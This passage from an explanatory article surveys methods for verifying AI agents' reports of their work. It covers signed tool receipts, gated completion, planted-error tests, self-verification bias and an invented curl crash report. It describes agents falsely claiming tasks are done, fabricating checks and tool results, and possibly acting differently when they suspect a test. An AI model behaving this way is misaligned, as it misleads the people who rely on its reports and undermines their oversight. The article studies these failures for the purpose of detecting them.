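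In their example, an agent updates a user's savings report and replies that the work is done. The saved report gives the user's Amazon spending as $1,147, but the account data in the log came to $1,832.48. Sauron finds the mismatch by reading both the report and the log. It also rejects a proposed claim that the agent emailed the report, because it can't retrieve the cited source.

On 2,586 human-labelled criteria from 100 sessions, Sauron found 97% of the unmet criteria, and 94% of those it flagged were unmet. The best rival, Gandalf, which could inspect the final state but not the log, reached 94% and 90%. Sauron cost about $3 a session with GPT-5.6 Sol and Gandalf about $4. A judge that read only the agent's reply cost less than a dollar but did far worse. Sauron marks a criterion as unmet if it runs out of budget before deciding, so an "unmet" verdict can mean missing evidence rather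 than evidence of failure.

### Evidence the model cannot write

Records are useful only if the model can't invent them. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes NabaOS, a system in which the software around the model runs every tool and issues a receipt. The receipt contains the tool's name, the time, and hashes of the input and output, which are short codes computed from the data that change if the data changes even slightly. The software signs the receipt with a secret key that the model never sees. If the model cites a receipt that doesn't exist, the software can detect this immediately.

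*Epistemic Guard* (2026) moves the signing into a process separate from the agent. Its receipts also distinguish a call that never ran from one that ran and failed. A report can easily describe both as "the tool returned an error".

*Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (Ren, 2026) applies a stricter rule to questions about tables. A statement can be labeled "verified" only if it follows from data that a tool issued. The system, EG-VAR, uses Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

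Suppose the question is which state in a table has the highest rate of HIV infection. EG-VAR answers it as follows:

1. A model translates the question into a formal statement with a gap where the answer should go.
2. The model requests data from the table. The software runs the query and issues a payload, which contains the result together with a marker that only the software can create.
3. Rules prepared in advance connect the contents of the cells to statements about the world. For example, they establish that an entry in the "state" column names the state to which the rate in that row applies.
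4. The model fills in "Alabama" and proposes a proof.
5. Lean checks the proof. If it is valid, the answer becomes "verified". If not, the model can try again, and the system abstains when it runs out of attempts.

The model can propose anything in steps 1 and 4, but it can't create the marker in step 2, so an invented cell value can't support a verified answer. Evidence has four grades, from verified down to speculative, and a conclusion can't have a higher grade than its weakest premise.

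Ren tested EG-VAR on 120 unambiguous questions about tables. With formal statements prepared in advance, it answered all 120 correctly using Claude Sonnet 4.6. The same model answered 114 correctly with the same tools but no proofs, and 107 with only the table.

Another test used tables altered to contradict common knowledge, such as by changing a mountain's height. With tools alone, Sonnet followed the altered table in 34 of 40 cases and gave the real-world answer in the other six. EG-VAR followed the table every time. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, also followed it every time with tools alone, so proofs aren't always necessary to prevent this error.

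When Sonnet had to translate the questions itself, its share of correct answers fell to 84.2%, below the 95% it had achieved with ordinary tools. Counting every case that Ren attributed to an ambiguous question or a faulty answer key as correct would raise the share to only about 90%. The model mistranslated the question in 3.3% of cases, and in 6.7% the system abstained or the model gave up.

The proof guarantees that the answer follows from the table under the prepared rules, but the formal statement may still misrepresent the user's question, and the rules may misinterpret the table. Someone also has to prepare and audit a set of rules for each source, although one set can serve many questions.

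### Goal-Autopilot

A system can also prevent an unattended agent from declaring its own work finished. In *Goal-Autopilot* (Deng, 2026), a model first turns the user's goal into a series of steps, each with a gate, a test that software can run. An audit compares the plan with the goal before work starts. The system then opens a fresh session for each unit of work and runs the gate afterwards. If the gate fails, the agent can try again a limited number of times before the system records a stall. The system marks the task "done" only if every gate has run and passed.

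Deng proves that the system can't falsely report success if three assumptions hold. Let *g*<sub>1</sub>, …, *g*<sub>*n*</sub> be the conditions that the gates test, and let *G* be the user's goal.

- **Sound gates:** if gate *i* passes, then *g*<sub>*i*</sub> is true.
- **Enforcement:** the system reports "done" only if all the gates have run and passed.
- **Coverage:** if *g*<sub>1</sub>, …, *g*<sub>*n*</sub> are all true, then *G* is true.

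If the system reports "done", enforcement means that every gate passed. If the gates are sound, every *g*<sub>*i*</sub> is true, and coverage then implies that *G* is true. Most of the risk lies in coverage, because a model writes the plan. In an early test, a user asked for a file called hello.py and the model wrote gates for hellopy.py. Another goal required a program to reject several kinds of dangerous file path, but the plan reduced them to one general test. In both cases, the agents passed the gates honestly without doing what the user had asked.

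Deng compared the system with Reflexion, in which a model reviews its failures and tries again, and StateFlow, which moves through a series of steps but can finish without passing a gate. Three models attempted 70 programming tasks five times under each system, with a ten-minute limit per attempt. Separate tests that the agents couldn't see determined whether the work was correct.

| System | Correct, reported done | Wrong, reported done | Correct, not reported done | Stalled |
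|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-Autopilot | 80 | 10 | 32 | 928 |
| Reflexion | 92 | 85 | 199 | 674 |
| StateFlow | 293 | 263 | 6 | 488 |

(Deng's own table lists 85 correct results for Goal-Autopilot, but that row would add up to 1,055 attempts instead of 1,050. The paper's breakdown by type of task gives 80.)

Deng emphasizes that Goal-Autopilot falsely reported success in 0.95% of attempts, compared with 8.10% for Reflexion and 25.05% for StateFlow. But a system that never reported success would score 0% on this measure. Someone who receives a "done" message needs to know how often such messages are wrong. Of Goal-Autopilot's 90 reports of success, 10 were false (11%), which is still a large improvement over Reflexion (48%) and StateFlow (47%).

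The major drawback was that Goal-Autopilot stalled in 928 of its 1,050 attempts. In 866 of those, the audit rejected the plan before the agent did any work. The tasks included 50 from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real bugs in open-source software. The system solved none of these in 750 attempts, stalling 745 times and falsely reporting success five times.

Deng attributes the difference between Goal-Autopilot and StateFlow to the gates, which StateFlow lacks despite its similar structure. But StateFlow also lacked the audit that stopped most of Goal-Autopilot's attempts, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the gates from the effect of refusing to start. A fairer test would apply the same audit to both systems.

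### Translating reasoning about code

Formal tools can also check some explanations of code, even when the code is hard to run. In *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), an agent reads the code and explains its answer in prose. A model then translates the explanation into formal facts, such as "the value set on line 2 reaches line 3", and a program called Soufflé applies logical rules to check whether those facts support the conclusion.

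One question concerned two loops that read text character by character. One loop reads a character and then checks whether it has passed the end of the text, while the other checks before reading. If the starting position is already past the end, only the first loop reads memory it shouldn't. The agent declared the two loops equivalent. The translated facts recorded which operation depended on which condition, and Soufflé used them to find that the loops differed.

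Sistla and colleagues tried this on 20 pairs of programs, using Gemini 2.5 Pro, now an old model. The agent misjudged eight pairs. The formal check caught six of those errors but also rejected three correct answers. The six errors it caught were all false claims of equivalence, so a checker that always answered "not equivalent" would have caught them too. The check is strict and declared only three of the 20 pairs equivalent, but it was right about all three, which is better evidence for it than the errors it caught.

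On another 20 questions, the agent had to explain why a program had used a variable before giving it a value. It tried each question five times, and people judged 88 of the 100 explanations valid. The formal check confirmed only 18 of the 88, mainly because the model had left out facts when translating. Repeating the translation five times and combining the facts raised this to 36, and 13 of the 20 bugs then had at least one confirmed explanation. The check confirmed no invalid explanations, but it still left most of the valid ones undecided.

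A complete check confirms that the facts are true of the code and that the conclusion follows from the facts. Sistla and colleagues checked only whether the conclusion follows, and left checking the facts for future work. If the model translates a line of code wrongly, Soufflé can correctly derive a conclusion from a false fact. The word-count table had the same weakness, since the count was right for a sentence that the model had miscopied.

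### Accurate records with something missing

A signature can protect a record from tampering without making it complete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a signed log in which each entry contains a hash of the one before it, so later changes would be visible. The log passes every check and records three external emails with attachments. The mail gateway, which handles outgoing messages, recorded four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route the log doesn't cover, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the account.

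A checker who consulted only the signed log would have marked "the agent sent three emails" as supported. Comparing records written by separate systems can expose such a discrepancy but may not explain it. When the evidence can't settle a claim, *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* calls the claim undecidable and specifies what the operator should record in future.

A complete record can also cover the wrong thing. The plug-in test mentioned earlier did pass, but it used a stand-in for the live service. In the five-claim example, "48 passed" would support a claim about those 48 tests, but not a claim that the service was ready for customers. The procedure therefore has to specify both the kind of record required and what it must cover.

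### Tool output that misleads

A tool can work correctly and still describe its result badly. Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, found this problem in a research assistant for a historical archive in New York. The archive had 4,772 documents dated to 1920, but the search tool returned at most 20. Its output began "Found 20 document(s)", with no indication of the limit. If an agent reported that the archive had only 20 such documents, a verifier comparing that answer with the tool's output would miss the error because the two matched.

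The system had related faults elsewhere. A tool for searching within a document reported a full-text search after reading only the first million characters. An early draft of the tool presented an estimated page number as exact. The archive numbered its documents and page scans separately, but the output didn't label which kind of number it was showing. Nearly every document number also belonged to an unrelated scan, so an agent could cite the wrong item without triggering an error.

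Jeffries wrote two descriptions of each of 40 tool results, one with the misleading wording and one that supplied the missing information. Three models answered questions from each description five times, for 1,200 answers. The table shows how often the models made a claim that the evidence didn't justify in the 32 cases kept for the main analysis.

| What the misleading wording left out | Misleading wording | Clear wording |
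|---|---|---|
| How much of the text the tool had searched | 100% | 8% |
| That there were more results | 62% | 0% |
| That the page number was an estimate | 100% | 20% |
| Which numbering system an identifier belonged to | 100% | 94% |

Besides supplying facts, some versions of the clear wording included instructions about what not to say, such as not telling the user that a word was absent from the document. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the agent following instructions.

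To test verifiers, Jeffries kept a false answer fixed and changed only the tool's description. For the first three kinds of fault, three models accepted the false answers all 90 times with the misleading wording and rejected them all 90 times with the clear wording. The change made little difference for identifiers, where the models accepted 18 of 30 false answers with the misleading wording and 14 of 30 with the clear wording.

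The verifiers may have been doing what they were asked. Jeffries had asked whether the tool's output supported the answer, and the misleading output often did. In a further test, two verifiers judged each of 46 false answers that agents had actually written. They accepted 96% when asked whether the answer was supported and 98% when asked whether it was correct. Adding the facts that the tool had left out lowered acceptance to 61% under the first question and to zero under the second. A verifier therefore needs both those facts and a question that lets it use them.

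Jeffries chose cases where the system was known to be faulty, so these rates don't show how common misleading output is. The agents also had only one tool result and couldn't search again, though in practice they might be able to. But similar faults exist elsewhere. An audit by coding agents found that a tool in OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent system, reported a message as "not found" when it was just older than the part of the history the tool had searched. OpenClaw's maintainers accepted a fix. A tool in another system, Hermes, cut long lines at 500 characters without marking the cut.

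Most of these faults have simple remedies. A tool can report how much it searched, give the total number of matches, and label estimates. Better labels did little to prevent mix-ups between identifiers, so Jeffries recommends that the software enforce the difference, for example by rejecting a document number where a scan number is required.

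## Testing a checker by changing what it checks

When a model reads a proof and approves line 14, no log entry shows whether it examined the line. One way to test this is to introduce an error in line 14 and ask again. If the approval depended on what the line contains, the reply should change. Unlike the label experiments described earlier, which changed the labels on fixed texts, this method changes the artifact and keeps the request the same.

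### Four versions of the same request

Suppose a company asks a model to check whether the entries in expenses.csv add up to the total at the bottom, and to report the number of entries and their sum. The file lists 20 expenses for March and gives the correct total, £4,120. The company makes the same request in four fresh sessions, each with a different version of the file.

| Version | Report after a real check | Report without a check | How an honest model could still look bad |
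|---|---|---|---|
| The original | 20 entries, £4,120, total correct | Total correct | The file contains a genuine error that nobody knew about |
| One entry changed from £85 to £58 | Entries add up to £4,093, £27 below the stated total | Total correct | The model adds up the entries but makes a slip |
| April's expenses under the same name | 26 entries, £5,310, total correct | Total correct, with invented figures or March's | The software supplies a stored copy of the March file |
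| No file | The file is missing | Total correct, perhaps with a sum | The model finds a copy in another folder |

The original provides a baseline, and repeating it shows how much the replies vary when nothing has changed. It can't expose an invented check, because a model that skipped the check would probably guess "total correct" anyway.

Planting an error is the most direct test, as long as the error is one the check should catch. Misspelling a restaurant's name wouldn't show whether the model added up the entries. A single missed error doesn't prove that the model skipped the check, since it may have done the check and made a mistake, like the evaluator that added 25 and 144 and got 159.

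Swapping in April's file catches reports based on what the model expects such a file to contain. April's total is also correct, so the verdict would be right even if the model never opened the file. The company therefore needs the figures as well as the verdict. Ren's altered tables, described in the previous section, were a milder version of this test.

The version with the missing file is the easiest to score, because any sum reported for that file is fabricated. But passing is weak evidence about how a model does ordinary work, since it may report that one file is missing and still approve another without reading it.

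Even a perfect result on all four versions shows only that the reply depends on the file. The reply may still describe adding up the column twice when the model did so only once.

### What 30 out of 40 shows

A model may answer the same request differently each time, so a useful test needs many planted errors. A checker that finds 30 out of 40 has a detection rate of 75%, but chance could easily have made that figure higher or lower. The 95% Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the underlying rate:

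(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *p* is the share of errors found, *n* is the number planted and *z* is 1.96. With *p* = 0.75 and *n* = 40, this comes to (0.798 ± 0.143) / 1.096, or about 60% to 86%. Finding 300 out of 400 would narrow the range to about 71% to 79%. A perfect score of 40 out of 40 gives a range of 91% to 100%, so the checker could still be missing one error in eleven.

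The formula assumes that the 40 results are independent. Ten errors in each of four files would provide less information than one error in each of 40 files, because a model that skips a file misses every error in it.

The detection rate also means little without results on clean artifacts. A checker that rejects three quarters of everything it receives, without reading any of it, will flag about 30 of 40 files with planted errors. Running the checker on the 40 originals as well shows how often it reports an error when none was planted.

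Suppose the checker rejects 30 of the 40 faulty copies and 24 of the 40 originals. Each faulty copy is paired with its original, so the evidence comes from pairs where the two verdicts differ. There might be six of these, with the checker rejecting the faulty copy and accepting the original every time. If the planted errors had no effect, a split this one-sided would occur by chance about 3% of the time (2 × 0.5<sup>6</sup>). The checker therefore probably does respond to errors, but the planted error changed its verdict in only 15% of pairs, far less than the 75% of faulty copies it rejected.

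### Planted errors in mathematical solutions

In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) tested evaluators of mathematical reasoning using planted errors and clean originals. They took the originals from PRM800K, a dataset in which people labelled each step of model-written solutions to competition problems, and kept 450 solutions with every step labelled correct and useful. The median solution had 13 steps.

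In each solution, a language model rewrote one step so that it looked plausible but no longer followed from what came before. The step lay between 30% and 90% of the way through, so an evaluator couldn't find it by looking only at the beginning or end. One rewrite changed "add 19*x*" to "subtract 19*x*". Another changed "5! = 120" to "4! = 24" (5! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 5). The equation 4! = 24 is true but wrong for that solution, so an evaluator that checked only the arithmetic would approve it.

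Three evaluators, all now old, did two tasks. In the first, they saw the solution up to the altered step and judged whether that step followed. In the second, they saw the whole solution and had to locate the first faulty step or report that there was none. They also did both tasks with the unaltered solutions.

| | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judging one step** | | | |
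| Altered steps rejected | 82.7% | 94.7% | 92.0% |
| Sound steps rejected | 11.4% | 29.6% | 10.4% |
| **Judging a whole solution** | | | |
| Error reported in altered solutions | 89.3% | 88.4% | 94.2% |
| Exact step located | 57.6% | 55.8% | 68.0% |
| Error reported in sound solutions | 54.9% | 49.3% | 40.4% |

DeepSeek rejected the most altered steps, but it also rejected nearly three times as many sound steps as either GPT-4.1 or o4-mini. Subtracting each model's rejection rate for sound steps from its rate for altered steps leaves 82 points for o4-mini, 71 for GPT-4.1 and 65 for DeepSeek, so DeepSeek ranks last on this measure.

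When checking whole solutions, the evaluators reported an error 26 to 33 percentage points more often than they located it. Mittal and Arike conclude that finding a faulty step is much harder than noticing that something is wrong. False alarms could also explain the gap. The evaluators reported errors in 40% to 55% of the sound solutions, and a false alarm before the altered step would count as detecting the error but not locating it.

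The altered steps were about 60% of the way through each solution on average. If false alarms fall evenly along a solution, about 60% of them would come before the altered step. Those early false alarms would affect 24% of solutions for o4-mini, 33% for GPT-4.1 and 30% for DeepSeek, close to the actual gaps of 26, 32 and 33 points. All three evaluators did tend to name too early a step.

This rough calculation doesn't explain every error. When DeepSeek reported a fault, it was off by one step about 13% of the time, which could be a numbering slip. Some apparent false alarms may also be real gaps that the human labellers let pass. But much of the difference between detection and location could arise because evaluators report faults too readily, rather than because they struggle to locate errors they have detected.

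Asking about one step at a time produced fewer false alarms per question, but the false alarms add up over a whole solution. If o4-mini wrongly rejects 10.4% of sound steps, and its mistakes are independent, it would reject at least one step in about 76% of sound 13-step solutions.

Mittal and Arike also tested whether evaluators notice missing steps. They deleted 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the steps in the middle part of each solution and asked the evaluators to score its completeness from 0 to 4. At 70%, a 13-step solution loses six steps. The average scores were still 2.91 for o4-mini, 2.95 for GPT-4.1 and 3.29 for DeepSeek, compared with a reference score of 2.17.

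GPT-4.1 also produced the reference scores, and it was given the full solution and the deleted steps. This extra information may have made its scores too strict, because a competent reader can often fill in a line of routine algebra. The evaluators' scores fell as more steps were deleted, so the evaluators responded to the text to some extent, but they were poor at telling which solutions had lost the most. Even at the highest level of deletion, the rank correlation between their scores and the reference was at most 0.33, where 1 would mean the same order.

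### Missing attachments and unavailable tools

Anthropic runs a large-scale version of the missing-file test, which for Claude Mythos Preview used two sets of 500 prompts. In the first set, the prompt refers to something that isn't there, such as an attachment, an earlier conversation or the text that should have replaced a placeholder. In the second, the user asks the model to run code, read a file or query a database, but the model has no tool to do so.

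*Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online guide to the system card, gives the exact rates from Anthropic's charts. Mythos Preview avoided inventing anything in 93.8% of the replies about missing material and 84.8% of those about unavailable tools. On the unavailable-tool set, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 26.0% and Opus 4.5 scored 35.1%. Anthropic's later card for Mythos 5 gives matching figures for Mythos Preview, 94% and 85%.

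The comparison with Opus 4.6 exaggerates the improvement, because Anthropic picked prompts on which that model tended to invent things. Almost any other model would look better on them, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 reached 61.8% on the second set. The transcripts are better evidence of a real change. Earlier models often wrote both a tool request and an invented result, while Mythos Preview consistently said it lacked the tool and offered an alternative, such as a command for the user to run.

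Later models haven't improved steadily on these results:

| Model | Missing material | Unavailable tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 94% | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 92% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91% | 95% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 87% |

With 500 prompts, each rate has a margin of error of about three points or less. Mythos 5's small lead over Mythos Preview on unavailable tools could therefore be due to chance, but its 12-point deficit on missing material almost certainly isn't. The system card for Mythos 5.1, published in September 2026, has no separate section on these tests. Anthropic does report there that, in a broader automated audit, the model was less likely than its predecessors to invent inputs or falsely claim to have completed tasks.

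Every prompt in both sets lacks an attachment or a tool, so a model that always reported one missing would score 100%. Adding matched prompts that include the attachment or tool would expose such a model, just as the 40 original files expose a checker that rejects everything.

### Finding a flaw and reporting it

A test with planted errors needs a rule for what counts as finding one. In one test, Anthropic asks models to analyse a dataset using a small collection of code. Either the data has a planted flaw or the code handles the data badly. Claude Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 both identified the problem every time but described it differently.

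In one case, a script counted people with no recorded age as 0 years old. Two of the 42 records had no age, so the script gave an average of 35.24 when it should have been about 37. Opus 4.8 corrected the average and told the user what it had changed. Mythos 5 kept the zeros and called them the script's "convention", though it warned that they lowered the results and offered to leave them out.

Both models had plainly looked at the data, so both should pass a test for fabricated checks. Mythos 5 might score lower on a test of how useful the reports are, because a hurried reader could take "convention" to mean the figure was fine.

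### Planted errors and natural ones

A checker may be better at finding planted errors than the errors that people and models actually make. In 247 of the 450 solutions that Mittal and Arike altered, the rewritten step differed from the original by little more than a number or an operator. When judging single steps, o4-mini caught 93% to 95% of these errors. It caught only 81% of the errors in the 37 steps that the rewriting model had reworded more heavily, although that group is too small for a precise estimate. A test that only swaps digits could therefore overrate a checker.

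The steps after a planted error can also reveal it. Mittal and Arike did not change the later steps, so a solution may subtract 19*x* in one line and continue as if it had added it. After a natural mistake, the later lines usually build on the wrong result, as they do in execution traces. An evaluator that sees the whole solution can catch a planted error because it contradicts the lines before and after it, but a natural error may contradict only the lines before it.

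A model checking its own work is also likely to overlook errors that come from its own misunderstanding, as Kimi K3 did with the material parameter it misread. Kimi K3's tests might have caught a different error that a researcher had planted in its program, but that would not show that the model could catch its own misreading.

Testers can get more natural errors by restoring mistakes that people have already found. *Is Claude Mythos the most dishonest*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out a suitable one in Anthropic's system card. Anthropic captioned a chart as showing dishonesty rates, and Mythos Preview has the highest bar, at 80.0%. But Anthropic writes beside the chart that Mythos Preview was the most consistent model, so the chart evidently shows honesty rates.

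The post's author gave the document to Opus 4.6 and asked whether anything was wrong with its charts. The model named this chart first. The chart would mislead even if all its numbers were correct, so a test based on altered numbers would not include this kind of error. But one success doesn't establish a detection rate, and the question had already directed the model to the charts.

### Models that recognize a test

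Planted errors will also give too favourable a result if a model checks more carefully when it suspects a test. The UK government's AI Security Institute examined Mythos 5 before its release. In its comments in Anthropic's system card, the institute reports that all the models it tested could tell its evaluations from ordinary use when prompted to do so. It also couldn't rule out that models act on this knowledge without mentioning it. But the institute was testing whether models would sabotage safety research, and a file of expenses with one wrong entry may look much less like a test.

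A model can also suspect it is being tested without writing anything about it. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a wiki page about the model, quotes Anthropic's estimate, based on an analysis of the model's internals, that the model privately considered this possibility in about 29% of the transcripts from its main behavioural tests. Considering the possibility doesn't necessarily change how carefully a model works, so the 29% doesn't measure how far off the test results are.

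Suspicion could also make a model look worse than it is. If the model takes a request about a missing file as an exercise, it may invent the contents to play along, although it would have told a real customer that the file was missing. The direction of the bias is therefore uncertain and may differ between planted errors and missing files.

Tests also differ from ordinary work in length. Anthropic describes its tests of diligence, including the one with flawed data, as simple and short, and expects failures to be most likely in long sessions. A model that spots a wrong age in a small script may miss the same error after several hours of other work.

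The company with the expenses file could reduce both problems by planting errors in its normal work. It would change an entry in a small share of the files and send them through the usual system with the same instructions as always. Most files in a long session should have no planted error, or the model may start checking for planted errors. The company would also have to record its changes and restore the original files afterwards to keep wrong figures out of its accounts.

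## How much a model-written audit should change one's mind

A company can estimate how often its checker misses errors by planting some in its files. It still has to decide how far to trust a particular file that passed. Like a negative medical test, a pass is evidence whose value depends on how often defective files also pass.

### What a pass is worth

In a hypothetical example, a company has a model audit every program it buys and report whether the program meets the company's standard. One program in five is defective. A real check catches 90% of the defective programs and passes 95% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 programs, it passes 20 of the 200 defective ones and 760 of the 800 sound ones. Of the 780 that pass, 20 are defective, so a pass lowers the chance of a defect from 20% to 2.6%.

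The general form of this calculation is Bayes' rule:

P(*D* | pass) = P(pass | *D*) P(*D*) / (P(pass | *D*) P(*D*) + P(pass | *S*) P(*S*)),

where *D* means that the program is defective and *S* that it is sound.

Now suppose the model fabricates a share *f* of its audits, and that a fabricated audit always reports a pass. A defective program then passes with probability 0.1(1 − *f*) + *f*, and a sound one with probability 0.95(1 − *f*) + *f*.

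| Fabricated audits | Defective programs that pass | Sound programs that pass | Chance of a defect after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0% | 95.0% | 2.6% |
| 2% | 11.8% | 95.1% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 19.0% | 95.5% | 4.7% |
| 30% | 37.0% | 96.5% | 8.7% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 20.0% |

If the model fabricates every audit, a pass should not change the company's mind. About 2% of the public coding sessions described earlier contained severe overselling and a third contained some, often just one overstated remark, so 30% is probably too pessimistic for most current models.

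The table also assumes that fabrication is equally likely for sound and defective programs. A model might skip more checks on long, tangled programs, which tend to have more defects. If it fabricated half of the audits for defective programs and a quarter for sound ones, the overall rate would still be 30%, but the chance of a defect after a pass would rise from 8.7% to 12.5%.

In this example, fabrication makes a pass weaker evidence but does not affect a reported defect. A program that fails its audit is defective 82% of the time, whatever the value of *f*, because fabricated checks never report a defect. If the fabricated 30% always reported a defect instead, that figure would drop to 41%.

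### When a second audit helps

A second audit helps much less when the two audits tend to be fabricated together, for instance because neither model could open the program. If 30% of audits are fabricated, the chance of a defect is 8.7% after one pass. A second pass lowers it to about 3.5% if fabrication in one audit is independent of fabrication in the other, but only to 7.6% if either both audits are fabricated or neither is.

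A third pass of that kind would raise it slightly, to 7.7%. Real checks wrongly reject 5% of sound programs, so a long run of passes starts to suggest that the checks were not run.

Real audits can also miss the same defects. If two checks miss defects independently of each other, the chance of a defect after both pass is 0.3%. If the second check misses every defect that the first one missed, it adds no information, and the chance is 2.7%.

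### Models that accept their own errors

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, measured how strongly such failures cluster when a model checks its own answers. They tested six small open-weight models that can read images on five sets of questions about medical images. Each model answered the questions, then, in a fresh session, saw the image, the question and the proposed answer, and judged whether the answer was correct. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers.

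To test whether this was only because the models accept almost anything, the researchers had each of the six models judge wrong answers from all six, without saying which model wrote them. They then adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were. Every model was still more likely to accept its own errors, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. A model that accepts half of the other models' wrong answers would accept about 70% of its own at an odds ratio of 2.32, and about 90% at 8.53.

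The judges didn't know whose answers they were reading, so loyalty to their own answers is an unlikely explanation. A model that mistakes a shadow for a fracture when answering will probably make the same mistake when checking. When the researchers hid the wrong answer and had the model solve the problem again, it gave the same or a compatible wrong answer 79.0% of the time. Solving a problem again is a real check, but it may add very little information when the same model does it.

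Jin and colleagues also replaced each image with a similar one from the same collection. The models still accepted 66.4% of the wrong answers they had accepted before, and 70.4% of the correct ones. These figures show that having the right image did little to help the models tell good answers from bad. They don't prove that the models ignored the image, since some answers would be right for both.

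A narrower question worked somewhat better. Suppose the proposed answer puts a patch of fluid in the left lung and a second attempt puts it in the right. The model turns the disagreement into a neutral question about which side looks whiter. A fresh session answers that question without seeing either diagnosis, and the model then compares the observation with the two answers. An early version of this method overturned 23.9% of the wrong acceptances and 12.1% of the correct ones. The underlying counts imply that about 57% of the accepted answers were wrong before the extra check and about 54% after it. The full method, MirageCheck, lowered the rate of wrong acceptances by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best method that only hid the answer.

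The company should not use any of these rates directly in its calculation. The models are small, and in a separate comparison they accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 points more often on medical images than on general ones. Images also lack the easy checks available elsewhere, such as substituting a solution back into an equation. The experiment is better evidence that a model's second look tends to fail where its first one did than of how often this happens.

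### Independent tests for agent-built software

A second auditor can do more with code, because it can write and run new tests. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) compared the tests that a coding agent wrote for its own program with tests from a separate verifier. The agent, Claude Sonnet 5.5, built three small services (for documents and payments, room bookings, and equipment loans) from written specifications. The verifier started in a fresh session, wrote its first tests from the specification alone, then read the program and added more.

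All 15 of the agent's programs were correct, so the researchers measured both sets of tests against 46 faults planted in reference versions of the services. Each fault was subtle enough to get past the basic tests the agent had received.

| Who wrote the tests | Planted faults detected | Correct programs blocked (of 15) | Blocked after repairing the test software |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent that built the program | 85.1% | 0 | 0 |
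| A fresh session of the same model | 95.4% | 14 | 8 |
| A fresh session of GPT-5.5 | 85.1% | 4 | 0 |

The fresh session's advantage comes from 11 of the 46 faults, which it detected more often than the builder did. The builder detected one fault more often, and the two tied on the other 34. Two of the 11 faults tied payments and page markers to a single login instead of to the user. The builder had handled both correctly in its own program and never tested them, so it detected neither fault in any run. The fresh session caught them in 6 cases out of 10. On the equipment-loan service, the two sets of tests did equally well.

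After the experiment, Sion and April discovered that their test software called every test without inputs. A test designed to run repeatedly with different inputs therefore failed on every program, including the reference version. This accounted for 282 of the 323 verifier tests they had counted as invalid. Before they found the error, the numbers of blocked programs had looked alarming. One clue came from the agent being tested, which left its program unchanged and replied that the verifier's tests had crashed because the software called them without their arguments.

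Even with the software repaired, the fresh session's tests blocked 8 of the 15 correct programs. Only 0.7% of those tests were wrong, but each program faced many tests, and failing one was enough to block it. A verdict of "blocked" alone would have been close to useless, but a person could have settled most cases quickly with a list of the failed tests and the agent's objections.

Sion and April conclude that a fresh context mattered more than a different model, but their experiment is a weak test of that. It compares one pair of models, and GPT-5.5 used a little over half as much text as Sonnet did. More importantly, the builder never misread a specification. A verifier from another company should help most when the builder has misread the task in a way that a related model would repeat, as Kimi K3 might have done with its material parameter.

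### Auditors that trust a reassuring tool

Two audits can also fail together because one relies on the other. Liu and Gao studied this in the main part of the project that included their small test of execution traces. Models audited C and C++ functions for security flaws using notes from a static-analysis tool, which examines code without running it. For each risky operation, such as reading from a list, the notes listed the safety checks that applied and what remained unprotected.

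The functions came in pairs, one with a known flaw and one with the flaw fixed. The researchers could therefore give the auditor two kinds of false note, a false assurance that the flawed version included the missing check or a false alarm that the repaired version lacked it. The auditor could refute either by reading the function.

The model deepseek-chat recognized 75% of the flawed functions when given true notes. False assurances about the same operations lowered this to 64%. False alarms were meant to reduce the share of repaired functions that the model correctly cleared, but they raised it from 67% to 79%. The model disputed the false alarm in 80% of its answers but the false assurance in only 28%. Liu and Gao suggest that the model looks for a check when warned that it is missing, but stops looking when assured that it exists.

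They then repeated the comparison on seven models they had not used before. False assurances moved verdicts towards "safe" by 11 percentage points on average, and false alarms moved them away from "vulnerable" by 6. The share of flawed functions that GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 recognized fell by 19 points for each model when it was given a false assurance. But Kimi K2.6 called nearly everything vulnerable, and neither kind of note changed its verdicts much.

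Inability to check the notes explains only part of this. When deepseek-chat had to check each note separately, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. In a later test on new functions, the researchers ran this separate check first and showed the auditor which notes the code contradicted. The auditor's accuracy on flawed functions with false assurances rose from 54% to 66%. A second model, Qwen-Plus, gained 6 points, which could be due to chance. Simply rewording the assurances as claims to verify gained 18 points in an early trial, but most of that gain disappeared on fresh data.

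Liu and Gao wrote the false notes themselves and showed each function in isolation, so the size of the effect could be quite different in a working product. Still, a company that passes the first auditor's "no problems found" to the second is giving it the kind of statement that these models tended not to check.

### Invented crashes in security reports

Fabricated audits can also report defects that don't exist. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, have received many such reports. One from May 2025, *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit* (evilginx, 2025), described a supposed flaw that let a malicious server corrupt curl's memory. It included code for the server, a launch script, and output from a debugger (a tool for inspecting running programs) in which curl crashed at a particular memory address inside a named function.

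The function doesn't exist in curl, according to heise's *cURL maintainer*, an article on the reaction to the report. The submission called the debugger output "expected", which would make it a prediction, but then described what analysis of the crash had revealed. A smaller sign was that the submission's two file identifiers, 1a2b3c4 and d4e5f6a, look like placeholders. Git, the system that tracks changes to code, computes such an identifier for each version of a file. The report was closed as "not applicable".

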